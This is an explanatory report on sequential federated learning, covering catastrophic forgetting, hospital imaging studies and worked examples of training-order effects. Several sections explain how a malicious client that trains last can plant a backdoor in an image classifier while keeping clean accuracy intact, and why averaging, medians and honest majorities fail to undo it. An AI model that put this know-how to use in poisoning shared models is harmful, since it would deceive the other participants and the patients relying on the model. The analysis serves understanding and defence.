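# Sequential learning: training a shared model one client at a time, and the risk from a malicious client that trains last

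## How a model is trained by one client after another

In sequential learning, several organisations train one neural network together without sharing their data. One trains the network on its own data and sends it to the next, which continues the training and passes it on. The method is a form of federated learning, a term that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on the data on people's phones without uploading it. Researchers call the participants clients, whether they are phones, banks or hospitals.

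When clients train a model one after another, later training partly overwrites earlier training, so the last client can have more influence on the finished model than its share of the data would suggest. If that client is malicious, it can leave hidden behaviour in the model, and no other client trains afterwards to weaken that behaviour.

### Five hospitals and one model

Suppose five hospitals want a network that marks tumours on brain scans. No hospital has enough scans of its own, and privacy law keeps them from pooling what they have. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, calls this the "cross-silo" setting. It typically involves 2 to 100 organisations that want a model trained on everyone's data but cannot hand over their own.

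The network is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training means adjusting them in small steps. For each step a hospital runs a small batch of labelled scans through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are far from the labels. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. The hospital moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

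w ← w − η · ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here w stands for the weights, b for the batch, ℓ for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through all of a client's training data. A higher learning rate fits the network to the current data faster, as Nuding's master's thesis *Federated Machine Learning* (2020) explains, but a rate that is too high can produce a worse model.

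One cycle, meaning one pass through all five hospitals, runs as follows:

1. The hospitals agree on an order and on an initial model, often one with random weights.
2. The first hospital takes K gradient steps on its own scans. This is its turn.
3. It sends the resulting weights, and no scans, to the next hospital.
4. That hospital starts from exactly these weights, takes K steps on its own scans and passes the result on. The remaining hospitals do the same.
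5. The weights that the fifth hospital hands over are the model at the end of the cycle. The group either releases this model or sends it back to the start for another cycle.

Li and Lyu (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, put the same procedure into two lines. In slightly simplified notation, let w(m, k) be the weights after the client in position m has taken k steps, and let M be the number of clients. Then

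w(m, 0) = w(m − 1, K) for every client after the first,

new model = w(M, K).

Implementations differ in how the model passes from one client to the next. In *Investigation of distributed learning for automated lesion detection in head MR images*, each institution sends the model directly to the next, without a server. Nuding describes a variant in which an intermediate machine stores the model and each client fetches it from there. This machine can keep a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after a given turn, but it does not combine the clients' models.

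### The contrast with parallel averaging

Most work on federated learning uses a different procedure, the federated averaging of McMahan and colleagues. A server sends the same weights to all the selected clients. They train at the same time, each on its own data, and return their results, and the server averages them in proportion to the number of examples each client holds:

new model = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n₅/n) · w₅

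In this formula, n₁ is the number of scans at the first hospital, w₁ is the set of weights it returned, and n is the total number of scans at all five hospitals. The weights from a hospital with a fifth of the scans count for a fifth of the average.

Starting from the same weights matters when models are averaged. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but with the same starting weights it did much better on the full training set than either network alone.

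Sequential learning has no such merging step. The clients' contributions combine only because each client starts from the model the previous one trained. A practical advantage, which Mayer points out in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, is that the clients need no central aggregation. Li and Lyu proved bounds on the error remaining after a given number of cycles, and when clients' data differ, these bounds are better for sequential learning than for parallel averaging. In their experiments, sequential learning also did better when the data differed extremely between many small devices. However, it takes time because every client has to wait its turn, and averaging sometimes works better. Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, got better models from averaging on real hospital data.

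### One pass or many

The chain can run once or repeat in cycles. In a single pass, each client has only one turn, so it tends to train for a long time. In cyclic training, turns are usually short. Sheller and colleagues used one epoch per turn, but Pustozerova and Mayer, in *Information Leaks in Federated Learning*, gave each client 100 or 200 epochs per turn over five cycles.

The order of the clients can also stay fixed or change. Pustozerova and Mayer kept the same order in every cycle, so the same client always trained last. Li and Lyu's procedure draws a new random order each time.

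The setting has many names, partly because medical researchers and computer scientists have written about it separately. Sheller and colleagues call a single pass "institutional incremental learning" and repeated passes "cyclic institutional incremental learning". *A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* calls these "single weight transfer" and "cyclic weight transfer". Computer scientists mostly write "sequential federated learning", sometimes with "serial" or "cyclic" in place of "sequential", and often use "round" for what this report calls a "cycle". The abbreviation SFL is ambiguous because Li and Lyu use it for sequential federated learning, while in work on split learning, where clients run the outer layers of a network and a server runs the middle, it usually means split federated learning.

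### Why later training overwrites earlier training

How much the order matters depends on how alike the clients' data are. If someone shuffled all the scans and dealt them out at random, each hospital would hold a small, representative sample. The data would then be i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), and a step that lowers the loss at one hospital would on average lower it at the others too. Real hospitals serve different populations and use different scanners, so their data are non-i.i.d. McMahan and colleagues define this as the case where one client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the loss over all clients.

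Each gradient step is computed from only the current batch, so it does nothing to preserve what the network learned at earlier hospitals. If the best weights for the fourth hospital's scans differ from the best weights for the first's, training at the fourth moves the network away from the weights that suit the first. The resulting loss of earlier learned behaviour is called catastrophic forgetting.

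In *SFedKD*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model forgets as it passes through 100 clients, each holding part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested the model on each class after every turn. Accuracy on single classes swung far more when the clients' data had different distributions (non-i.i.d.) than when the distributions were the same (i.i.d.). The model did best on a client's data right after training on it, and quickly lost this advantage once the next client took over. It forgot more when the clients' data differed more.

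Forgetting is rarely total. Sheller and colleagues' cyclic models improved from cycle to cycle, which could not happen if each turn wiped out the last. To reduce forgetting, Xu and colleagues have each client train against copies of earlier clients' models, which puts some pressure on the network to keep what those models had learned. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same overwriting when clients take turns in split learning, and describes countermeasures that revisit old knowledge or slow the updates down. These methods were designed for honest clients. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, each client computes the extra term that discourages forgetting during its own turn, so a malicious client can leave it out.

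### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The triggers in Nuding's experiments included a small, sticker-like coloured square on a photograph of a traffic sign. The attacker adds such squares to some of its training images, relabels those images as the class it wants, and trains as usual, so the network learns to associate the square with the false label. Natural features can also be triggers. Avent and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a model label every green car as a bird.

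Two numbers measure how well a backdoor attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, so it is 95 per cent if 950 of 1,000 ordinary images get the right label. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer, so it is 90 per cent if 900 of 1,000 images with the square get the attacker's label. The attacker wants both to be high, because a network that misread ordinary signs would soon arouse suspicion and be discarded by its owners. *FAROS* (2026), a paper on defending parallel averaging, counts an attack as successful only if the trigger works and the model's performance on clean inputs is indistinguishable from that of an honest model.

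### What the malicious client controls

Researchers usually assume that the attacker fully controls its own turn. It can read the incoming model, which it needs in order to train, and it can choose its data, labels, loss, learning rate and number of steps. It can also pass on any weights it likes, including ones that did not come from training. Avent and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker can only tamper with training examples, from model update poisoning, in which it alters what it sends. Model update poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, because poisoned data also result in altered weights.

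In Nuding's basic attack, the malicious client uses little of this freedom. It mixes poisoned images with honest ones, trains with the same settings as the other clients and passes the model on, so its turn looks normal from the outside.

The attacker can act only during its turn. It has no access to the other clients' data or training, and no control over the model after the hand-over. In the simplest case, it does not choose its place in the order either. The outcome of the attack therefore depends on that place, and "late" can mean several things. In the table, M is the malicious client, A to D are honest clients, and the cyclic cases have three cycles.

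| Sense of "late" | Order of turns | Malicious turns |
|---|---|---|
| Last in the only pass | A B C D M | 1 of 5 |
| Last in every cycle | A B C D M / A B C D M / A B C D M | 3 of 15 |
| Present only in the final cycle, in last place | A B C D / A B C D / A B C D M | 1 of 13 |

A client that trains last in every cycle can renew its backdoor each time the four honest clients' training weakens it. A client that joins only for the final cycle has one turn, on a model that has already trained on clean data for almost three cycles. The setting determines which of these an attacker can do. Avent and colleagues expect organisations in a small federation to take part continuously, whereas a phone among millions may train only once. They also cite work on parallel averaging in which a single poisoned contribution planted a backdoor, so one turn may be enough.

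### Why nobody catches it

The other hospitals cannot inspect the attacker's scans, because the arrangement exists to keep each hospital's scans private. Avent and colleagues refer to "private, uninspectable datasets", and note that the backdoor defences they review need a careful examination of the training data, a separate set of similar clean data, or full control over training. A federation may have none of these. A later client can still test the model on its own scans, but without the trigger this only measures clean accuracy, which a competent attacker has left intact. If the attacker trains last, there is no later client to run even this test.

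In parallel averaging, the server at least dilutes an attacker's contribution by averaging it with the others. Nuding reports that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the basic attack had very little influence on the averaged model, and that they turned to a stronger one in which the attacker scales up its weights so that the backdoor survives the averaging. The server can also replace the plain average with a statistic that is harder to manipulate, such as a median. These robust averages have a mixed record, and they rely on honest clients outnumbering the attackers. *FAROS*, for example, assumes an honest majority among the clients selected for each round.

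In sequential learning, the new model is the last client's output, written w(M, K) in Li and Lyu's second line. If five hospitals train in turn and the first four are honest, those four cannot change any weights after the fifth has finished. The clients' models are not averaged or put to a vote, so a robust average or an honest majority cannot undo the last client's changes.

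## Hospitals that trained a model in turn

Much of the evidence on sequential learning comes from medical imaging studies. The clients in these studies are all honest, so the results show how much a client's place in the training order matters when nobody exploits it.

Hospitals have practical reasons to train in turn. Parallel averaging needs a central server that someone has to pay for and everyone has to trust. Song, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Cyclical Weight Consolidation*, point out that a hospital may insist on controlling its own model to comply with regulations, and that partners often have very different hardware and connection speeds. Huang, Bert and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Incremental Transfer Learning*, argue that a server suits technology companies with huge numbers of weak devices. A medical collaboration usually has only a few centres, each with enough computing power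 to train the whole model. According to *Investigation of distributed learning for automated lesion detection in head MR images*, passing the model round works best when the list of participants is fixed.

### Four simulated institutions

Chang, Balachandar and colleagues compared several ways of training a model without sharing patient data in *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks* (2017; journal version 2018). Their main test used retinal photographs from a public competition, which clinicians had graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The researchers left out the mild cases, so the network only had to separate healthy eyes from clearly diseased ones. They randomly divided 6,000 patients among four simulated institutions of 1,500 each, with the same share of diseased eyes in each, which made the data i.i.d. They used another 3,000 patients for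 validation (checks during training) and 3,000 more for the final test.

They compared four ways of using all the data:

- **Pooled data:** one network trains on all 6,000 patients in one place. This is the benchmark, since it ignores the privacy problem.
- **Ensembling:** each institution trains its own network, and the four networks' outputs are averaged for every new image.
- **Single weight transfer:** one pass, in which each institution trains until the validation loss stops falling.
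- **Cyclical weight transfer:** repeated cycles, with turns of a fixed length between 1 and 20 epochs.

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on mammograms, where the network had to tell benign from malignant masses, and on 20 classes of everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Strategy | Retinal photographs | Mammograms | ImageNet |
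|---|---|---|---|
| One institution alone (mean of four) | 56.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| Ensembling | 60.0 | 61.1 | 38.6 |
| Single weight transfer | 68.1 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| Cyclical, passed on every 5, 10 or 20 epochs | 76.1 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| Cyclical, passed on every 1, 2 or 4 epochs | 77.5 | 69.2 | 48.3 |
| Pooled data | 78.7 | 70.7 | 48.9 |

Cyclical transfer did nearly as well as training on pooled data on all three collections. Passing the weights on more often helped slightly, by 1.4 percentage points on the retinal photographs, but required many more transfers. The mammogram results are the least certain because the test set had only 229 images, so a difference of two points is about five images.

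Chang and colleagues also split the 6,000 retinal patients among 20 institutions, 300 to each. A network trained at one of these institutions was right 49.8 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When all 20 took turns training a shared model, with one epoch per turn, it reached 78.7 per cent, the same as with pooled data. This result is the strongest argument for using the method in rare diseases, where no hospital has enough patients to train a useful model alone.

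### One pass against many cycles

Cyclical transfer beat a single pass by 8.7 points on the retinal photographs, 7.1 on the mammograms and 9.8 on ImageNet, averaged over all the transfer frequencies. One likely reason is that short turns prevent any institution, including the last, from pulling the model far towards its own images.

The gap is only indirect evidence of that influence, though. Chang and colleagues' institutions all had the same kind of data, so the model had nothing unusual to learn from the last one. Cycling also trains the network on every institution's images more than once, which would help even if the order did not matter. And the last turn clearly left much of the earlier learning in place, since the single-pass model did almost 12 points better on the retinal photographs than a network trained at one institution.

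Huang and colleagues tested position more directly. They divided small photographs in ten classes among five simulated centres and added visual noise to the images at one centre. They first put this centre last in every cycle, then swapped it with the third centre, keeping the images the same. They repeated each experiment 30 times. After five cycles, the model's average accuracy was 52.5 per cent with the noisy centre third and 50.2 per cent with it last. Pooled training reached about 55.6 per cent in both cases. Moving one honest centre from the middle to the end therefore widened the gap to pooled training from 3.0 to 5.4 points. After a single pass, the same move lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

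The same researchers also trained a network at four centres in turn to outline brain tumours. The last centre used a different MRI sequence. In an example run with a single pass, the model's performance on the first centre's scans improved after the second and third turns, then fell sharply after the fourth.

Sheller and colleagues trained a model on brain scans grouped by the hospital that contributed them, and found that a single pass through the hospitals heavily biased the model towards the last one. They ordered the hospitals from the smallest dataset to the largest because this had worked better than the reverse in early tests. The last hospital therefore had data from 88 of the 210 patients, and much of its influence would have been reasonable even if the data had been pooled.

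### Swings from site to site

Chang and colleagues' cyclical models improved fairly steadily. Sheller and colleagues doubt that this holds in general and suspect it depended on the i.i.d. data. When they split the data by actual hospital, performance dropped in every cycle when certain institutions trained the model. The problem can grow with the number of participants. According to the review *Federated learning for medical imaging radiology*, an earlier study with up to 32 institutions found that results had standard deviations ten times as high with sequential training as with parallel averaging.

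These swings make it hard to decide which model to release. Chang and colleagues kept the model they had after a set number of cycles, which leaves its quality to chance if quality depends on who trained last. Testing every model on every institution's data would solve this, but Sheller and colleagues note that normally only the institution that trained a model and the next in line see it.

The researchers tried two remedies. In both, each institution saves the model that did best on its own validation scans. The group then either picks one of the saved models at random or sends them all round and chooses the best overall. Quality was measured with the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the predicted tumour outline overlaps with the one drawn by experts. The random choice scored 0.824 and the best overall 0.853, compared with 0.857 for parallel averaging and 0.862 for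 pooled data. Sending the models round requires extra communication, but it lets the group release a model other than the one from the last turn.

Differences between scanners and cameras are enough to make a single pass unreliable. Huang and colleagues grouped retinal photographs by original image size, as a stand-in for the camera that took them, and treated each group as a centre. A single pass averaged 57.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points between repeats. Cyclical transfer reached 72.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which was still below the 79.7 per cent from pooled data.

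Song and colleagues varied the clients' data in another way, giving each of four clients a different mix of classes. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Early in training, the model's accuracy on a client's own test images could reach 100 per cent after that client's turn, then fall very low after the next client's turn. The low points rose as training went on, but only slowly under plain cyclical transfer.

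### Cyclical Weight Consolidation

Song and colleagues designed Cyclical Weight Consolidation to reduce these swings. The idea is to let each client change the model freely where earlier clients do not depend on it, and to hold back changes where they do. It works as follows:

1. **Score the weights.** During a client's turn, the method estimates how important each weight is for that client's data. Song and colleagues used an existing technique, synaptic intelligence, which keeps a running tally of how much each weight's movement has helped to lower the loss.
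2. **Add up the scores.** After the turn, the client adds its scores to a running total for each weight, written Cᵢ for weight number i. The next client needs these totals along with the model.
3. **Penalise changes.** The next client minimises its ordinary loss plus a penalty for moving weights away from the values it received:

   ℓ(w) + σ · Σᵢ Cᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ,received)²

Here σ sets the strength of the penalty. The first client in the first cycle has no penalty, because all the totals are still zero. At the start of each new cycle, the method multiplies every total by a number γ between 0 and 1 so that old scores fade.

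Suppose σ is 0.1 and two weights have totals of 5 and 0.1. Moving the first weight by 0.2 adds 0.1 × 5 × 0.2² = 0.02 to the loss, while the same change to the second adds only 0.0004. The client can move the first weight only if this lowers its ordinary loss by more than the penalty. Because the distance is squared, moving a weight twice as far quadruples the penalty.

The scores have to fade because the model keeps returning to the same clients. Each visit adds new scores, and without fading the totals would grow until the model could hardly change. The old scores also describe a network whose weights have since changed. Song and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for MNIST, so a score falls to one eighth of its original value after three new cycles have begun. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.9, which preserves the scores for much longer.

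The strength of the penalty, σ, needs tuning as well. On CIFAR-10, the model failed to learn properly without a penalty, and its performance still swung noticeably with σ = 1. It did best with σ = 10. With σ = 100 the swings disappeared, but accuracy settled at a lower value because the model could no longer learn enough from the clients.

The next table compares the results with plain cyclical transfer and parallel averaging. A smaller α means the classes are spread less evenly across the clients. The third collection contains photographs of skin disease, and the researchers averaged accuracy on it over the classes so that common diseases did not dominate the score.

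| Data | α | Plain cyclical transfer | With consolidation | Parallel averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 85.5 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 24.9 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 47.4 | 50.5 | 49.4 |
| Skin disease | 0.1 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 39.3 |
| Skin disease | 10.0 | 49.6 | 54.8 | 46.4 |

Consolidation helped most where the clients differed most. It did not always beat parallel averaging, which led by 46.1 to 44.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1. Consolidation also made training faster. On the most uneven version of MNIST, with one epoch per turn, it reached 75 per cent accuracy in 6 cycles, compared with 37 for plain transfer. With eight epochs per turn, consolidation needed 3 cycles, while plain transfer still needed 39.

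The table gives the best accuracy that each method reached at any point in training. This overstates how well plain cyclical transfer works in practice, since a group that stopped after a fixed number of cycles might stop at one of the points where accuracy was low.

Huang and colleagues' results cast doubt on how widely the approach applies. In nearly all their experiments, they found no significant gain over plain transfer from three methods that penalise changes to important weights, including synaptic intelligence. A stronger penalty made the model more stable but less accurate. Differences between the two studies may explain this. Huang and colleagues' centres differed mostly in image quality or equipment, while some of Song and colleagues' clients had almost no examples of certain classes. Huang and colleagues also did not let old importance scores fade.

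A different technique, learning without forgetting, worked better for Huang and colleagues. The client runs its own images through the model it received and penalises the new model when its outputs differ. When the noisy centre trained last in every cycle, this raised accuracy from 50.2 to 54.7 per cent, close to that of pooled training. They therefore recommend putting centres with unusual data last when using such a technique. This advice assumes that the centres are honest and apply the penalty.

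### Small clinical datasets

Zerka, Urovi and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy preserving distributed learning classifiers*, tested sequential training on far smaller datasets. They used four public datasets, one on breast cancer, one on liver disease and two on lung cancer, each with 224 to 349 patients for training. They trained three simple classifiers with far fewer weights than an image network. In one arrangement, two partners held two thirds and one third of the patients. In the most extreme, each patient counted as a separate partner, so the model learned from one patient at a time. They then shuffled these partners to see whether the order mattered.

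They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For logistic regression on the liver data, central training scored 0.76. Sequential training also scored 0.76 with two partners, and 0.73 with one patient per partner, or 0.74 after shuffling the order. None of the differences between central and sequential training, or between the two orders, was statistically significant.

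This result does not show that the methods are equally good, because the test sets had only 75 to 117 patients and the uncertainty was large. On one lung cancer dataset, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a centrally trained model ran from 0.48 to 0.79, a range that includes both guessing and useful prediction. Each partner's data was also a random sample of the same collection, so no partner's data differed systematically from the rest. According to the paper's disclosures, several of the researchers worked for or held shares in Radiomics, a medical image analysis company.

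### Simulations and real use

Most of these results come from simulations, in which one research team holds all the data and acts as each hospital in turn. Simulations can use real hospital data, as Sheller and colleagues did, and still leave out the network failures, local rules and human mistakes of a real collaboration.

*Distributed deep learning for robust multi-site segmentation of CT imaging* (2019) describes an early case of real sequential training. The researchers trained a network on head scans of patients with traumatic brain injury. The scans stayed at different institutions, and software passed the weights between the sites automatically. The resulting model did better than those trained at a single site. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first use of distributed learning on clinical images from different institutions. Remedios, Roy and colleagues also used cyclical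 weight transfer to find bleeding on CT scans in *Distributed deep learning across multisite datasets for generalized CT hemorrhage segmentation*.

*Distributed Learning for Melanoma Classification using Personal Health Train* (2021) falls between simulation and real use. The Personal Health Train is an infrastructure that sends an analysis to the places where data are stored. The researchers sent a model to three stations in turn, in different parts of Germany, but they had divided the skin images among the stations beforehand. The model moved on after every 40 epochs, and its training loss rose after each move, which the researchers attributed to catastrophic forgetting. Its final accuracy was 71.8 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for central training.

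More recent work on sequential training is mostly simulations and proposals. In 2025, researchers trained a model to predict patient falls, using one hospital's data and then a second hospital's, and ran the whole process on one machine (*The Potential of AI in Nursing Care*). *Distributed Learning and Inference Systems* (2025) sketches a national network in which a control centre works out the best order for a model to visit hospitals and how often to stop to check its performance. Outside medicine, *Federated Learning for Commercial Image Sources* (2025) proposes cyclical training to avoid the congestion caused by many devices uploading to a server at once. Clients can still pass the model through a server to hide who trained it last.

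By contrast, two real hospital networks that reported results in 2025 used a central server. *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* describes training on lung cancer scans at 12 institutions in eight countries. The centre with the slowest internet connection held up the whole process. Advocates of sequential training hope to avoid such delays, although a chain of hospitals also has to wait for a slow member. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* reports a similar client-server arrangement, in which each site had to approve the algorithm before running it.

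Research on sequential methods continued in 2026. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* combines a penalty on changing important weights with added privacy protection, and tests the combination on public chest X-ray collections. In *A Trust-Network-Based Federated Learning Framework for Multi-Center Aging Clock Prediction*, medical centres take turns training a model that estimates a person's biological age. One centre may pass the model to another only if the network contains a trust relation in that direction.

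## Why the last client counts most: an example worked by hand

The hospital studies measured how much an honest client's place in the order matters. Two toy calculations explain the effect and show what a malicious client gains by training last. In the first, the clients' aims conflict, so no model can satisfy them all. The second is closer to how a backdoor works, because a single model can satisfy every client.

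### Conflicting aims: one weight and five targets

Suppose the whole model is one number, w, and each client's data fit best at a particular value of it. For client number k this value is the target cₖ, and the client's loss is ½(w − cₖ)², so every gradient step moves w towards cₖ. Suppose also that in one turn a client closes a fraction a of the gap between the value it received and its target:

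wₖ = (1 − a) · wₖ₋₁ + a · cₖ

Each step with learning rate η closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, so K steps close a fraction a = 1 − (1 − η)^K of the original gap. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven steps close about 52 per cent of it.

Client k adds a · cₖ to the model. Each later client multiplies what it receives by (1 − a), which shrinks the earlier contribution. If there are N clients, N − k of them train after client k, so its share of the result after one pass is

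a · (1 − a)^(N − k)

For the last client, the exponent is zero, so the share is a. Each place earlier in the order multiplies the share by another (1 − a).

In this example, five clients train in turn with a = 0.5. From first to last, their shares of the final w are 0.03125, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the starting value keeps the remaining 0.03125. The starting value is 0, the four honest clients have a target of 0, and the attacker has a target of 10. If the attacker trains last, it receives 0 and moves w to 5. If it trains first, it also moves w to 5, but the honest clients then halve w four times, to 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and finally 0.3125. With the same data, the attacker therefore has 16 times as much effect on the final w when it trains last as when it trains first.

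Under parallel averaging, all five clients start from 0. The attacker returns 5 and the others return 0, so with equal amounts of data the average is 1.0. Every client's share is a/N, regardless of order. Averaging divides the attacker's contribution by five, while training last leaves it undiluted. An attacker that trains first has less influence than it would under averaging.

A malicious client is not limited to these shares. Under averaging, it would have to return 50 to bring the average to 10, and using a median instead would filter out such an outlier. If it trains last, it can train longer or write 10 into the model.

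### What repeated cycles change

If the five clients repeat the cycle in the same order with the attacker last, w is 5.0 after one cycle, 5.156 after two and 5.161 after three, and then barely changes. Each full cycle multiplies everything from earlier cycles by (1 − a)^N. Adding up these shrinking contributions gives client k's long-run share:

a · (1 − a)^(N − k) / (1 − (1 − a)^N)

For the last of five clients with a = 0.5, this is 0.5 / (1 − 1/32), or about 0.516. The first client's share is about 0.032. Repetition slightly increases the last client's share, because the starting value's share shrinks toward zero and is distributed among the clients. Repeated averaging would instead bring w to 2.0, the mean of the five targets, and give every client exactly a fifth.

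In each cycle, w falls from 5.16 after the attacker's turn to 2.58, 1.29, 0.65 and 0.32 as the honest clients train, then jumps back to 5.16 when the attacker trains again. Putting the attacker first eventually produces the same loop, but training then ends just before the attacker's next turn, at 0.32, instead of just after its turn, at 5.16. According to *Convergence Rate of Incremental Gradient and Newton Methods* (2015), Kohonen showed that steps of constant size, taken in a cyclic order on quadratic losses like these, may converge to such a loop, called a limit cycle, instead of a single point.

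Cai and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods as a Model of Forgetting*, derive the same long-run shares, but in their version a penalty for moving away from the previous model determines how much of the gap each turn closes. They prove that the last client's share is larger than 1/N for any fixed a. That share equals 1 divided by the sum 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which has N terms, all below 1 except the first. So for any fixed step size, there are sets of clients for which repeating the cycle never brings the model to the best compromise.

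Smaller steps bring the shares closer together. The table gives the long-run shares for five clients.

| Fraction of the gap closed per turn (a) | Last client's share | First client's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.516 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.160 |
| 0.01 | 0.204 | 0.196 |

But a small step size slows training. With a = 0.01, the model keeps 95 per cent of its starting value after one cycle, and it takes 60 cycles to bring this below 5 per cent. Cai and Diakonikolas found the same trade-off in a simulation with 100 to 200 tasks. All the targets were between 0 and 1 except the last, which was as large as the number of tasks, much like an attacker's. After 10,000 cycles, the error was lowest with a step size of around 0.00001. Larger steps gave the last target too much influence, and smaller ones left the model too far from the best compromise.

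Small steps even out the honest clients' shares, but they do not limit an attacker, which picks its own settings. They also make honest clients slower to repair damage. Suppose the honest clients use a = 0.01 and the attacker sets w to 10. If the attacker goes first, the four honest turns only bring w back to 9.6.

### Compatible aims: two requirements that one model can meet

Since a backdoor should leave clean accuracy intact, the attacker's aim is usually compatible with everyone else's, and this changes the arithmetic.

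The model in this example has two weights, written as a vector w. The honest clients need u · w = 0, where u is a vector of length 1 that stands for an ordinary input. The attacker needs v · w = 1, where v also has length 1 and stands for an input with the trigger. The angle between u and v is 60 degrees, so u · v = 0.5. Because this is not zero, training on one kind of input also affects the model's answer to the other. We call |u · w| the honest error and v · w the trigger response.

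Every client trains to convergence, meaning until the weights meet its requirement exactly. The gradient of the attacker's error always points along v, so the attacker can only change the weights by a multiple of v. Likewise, an honest client can only change them by a multiple of u. All the honest clients have the same requirement, so only the first one to train changes the weights.

With the attacker first and all weights starting at 0, the calculation runs as follows:

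1. The attacker adds v. The trigger response becomes 1, and the honest error becomes 0.5.
2. An honest client subtracts 0.5u to remove this error. That lowers the trigger response by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, to 0.75.
3. In the second cycle, the attacker only has to make up the missing 0.25, so it adds 0.25v. The honest error is now 0.125.
4. An honest client subtracts 0.125u, which lowers the trigger response by 0.0625, to 0.9375.

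When the attacker trains last, the honest clients have nothing to correct in the first cycle, because u · w is already 0. The attacker then adds v, so the model ends the cycle with a perfect trigger response and an honest error of 0.5. The table shows the model at the end of each cycle.

| Cycle | Attacker first: trigger response | Attacker last: trigger response | Attacker last: honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
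| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9375 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 1 | 0.031 |

When the attacker trains first, the honest error is 0 at the end of every cycle. Whichever side trains last meets its own objective exactly, but the other side's error shrinks to a quarter of its previous value with each cycle, so the order hardly matters after three cycles.

It fades because there is a pair of weights that meets both requirements. Once the model reaches it, every client's error and gradient are zero, so further turns change nothing and it doesn't matter where the group stops. With conflicting targets, no such pair exists, so each client always has an error to correct and the loop never shrinks.

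The effect of training order fades at a rate that depends on θ, the angle between u and v. Each cycle multiplies the remaining error by cos²θ. At 60 degrees, an attacker that trains first has a trigger response above 0.9 after two cycles. At 10 degrees, it needs 76 cycles. Training last therefore remains an advantage for a long time when the trigger barely changes the model's input.

### An attacker with only one turn

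In both calculations, the attacker can be a newcomer, because earlier training affects the result only through the value of w that the last client receives. With conflicting targets, honest clients can train for a thousand cycles and leave w at 0, and a newcomer that trains last still moves it to 5.0 with a = 0.5. An attacker that trained last in every cycle would reach 5.16.

When the aims are compatible, a newcomer gets the full trigger response of 1 in its only turn. However, its attack is easier to notice because the honest error is 0.5, compared with 0.031 for an attacker that has trained last for three cycles. The newcomer can avoid this error by training on ordinary and triggered inputs together, as in Nuding's basic attack, until the model meets both requirements. How well this works depends on whether its ordinary data resemble the other clients' data.

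The difference between the two cases is clear when an attacker trains once, early on, and then leaves. With conflicting targets, the attacker's effect falls from 0.3125 after the first cycle to about 0.02 after the second. With compatible aims, the trigger response stays at 0.75 forever. Once the honest clients' error is zero, their training no longer changes the model, and nothing in their data reveals the backdoor. Real networks have millions of weights and clients that stop well before convergence, so only experiments can show which case they resemble more.

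### The theory of forgetting

The two-weight calculation is a small instance of a theory from continual learning, in which a model trains on one task after another. Each task corresponds to a client's dataset. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied linear models with more weights than any single task can determine. They assumed that the model trains to convergence on each task and that at least one set of weights solves all the tasks.

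For each task, the weights that solve it form a flat surface, such as a line or a plane. Training to convergence moves the model to the nearest point on that surface, which mathematicians call a projection. The surfaces all meet at the joint solutions, so no turn can take the model further away from these. Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far. For two tasks with a single angle θ between them, they found that after t turns (t/2 cycles) it is at most

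½ · (cos²θ)^(t − 1) · (1 − cos²θ)

if the smallest joint solution has length 1. The formula has a surprising consequence. After one cycle, tasks at 45 degrees cause the most forgetting, because nearly identical tasks agree anyway and tasks at right angles do not interfere. As the cycles repeat, the worst angle moves towards zero. Very similar tasks disturb each other little, but they also correct each other slowly.

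A single pass has no such protection. Evron and colleagues constructed long sequences of tasks that left the model having forgotten almost everything, even though one set of weights would have solved all the tasks. Neighbouring tasks in these sequences are so similar that the model barely moves closer to the joint solution, and the last task is almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones.

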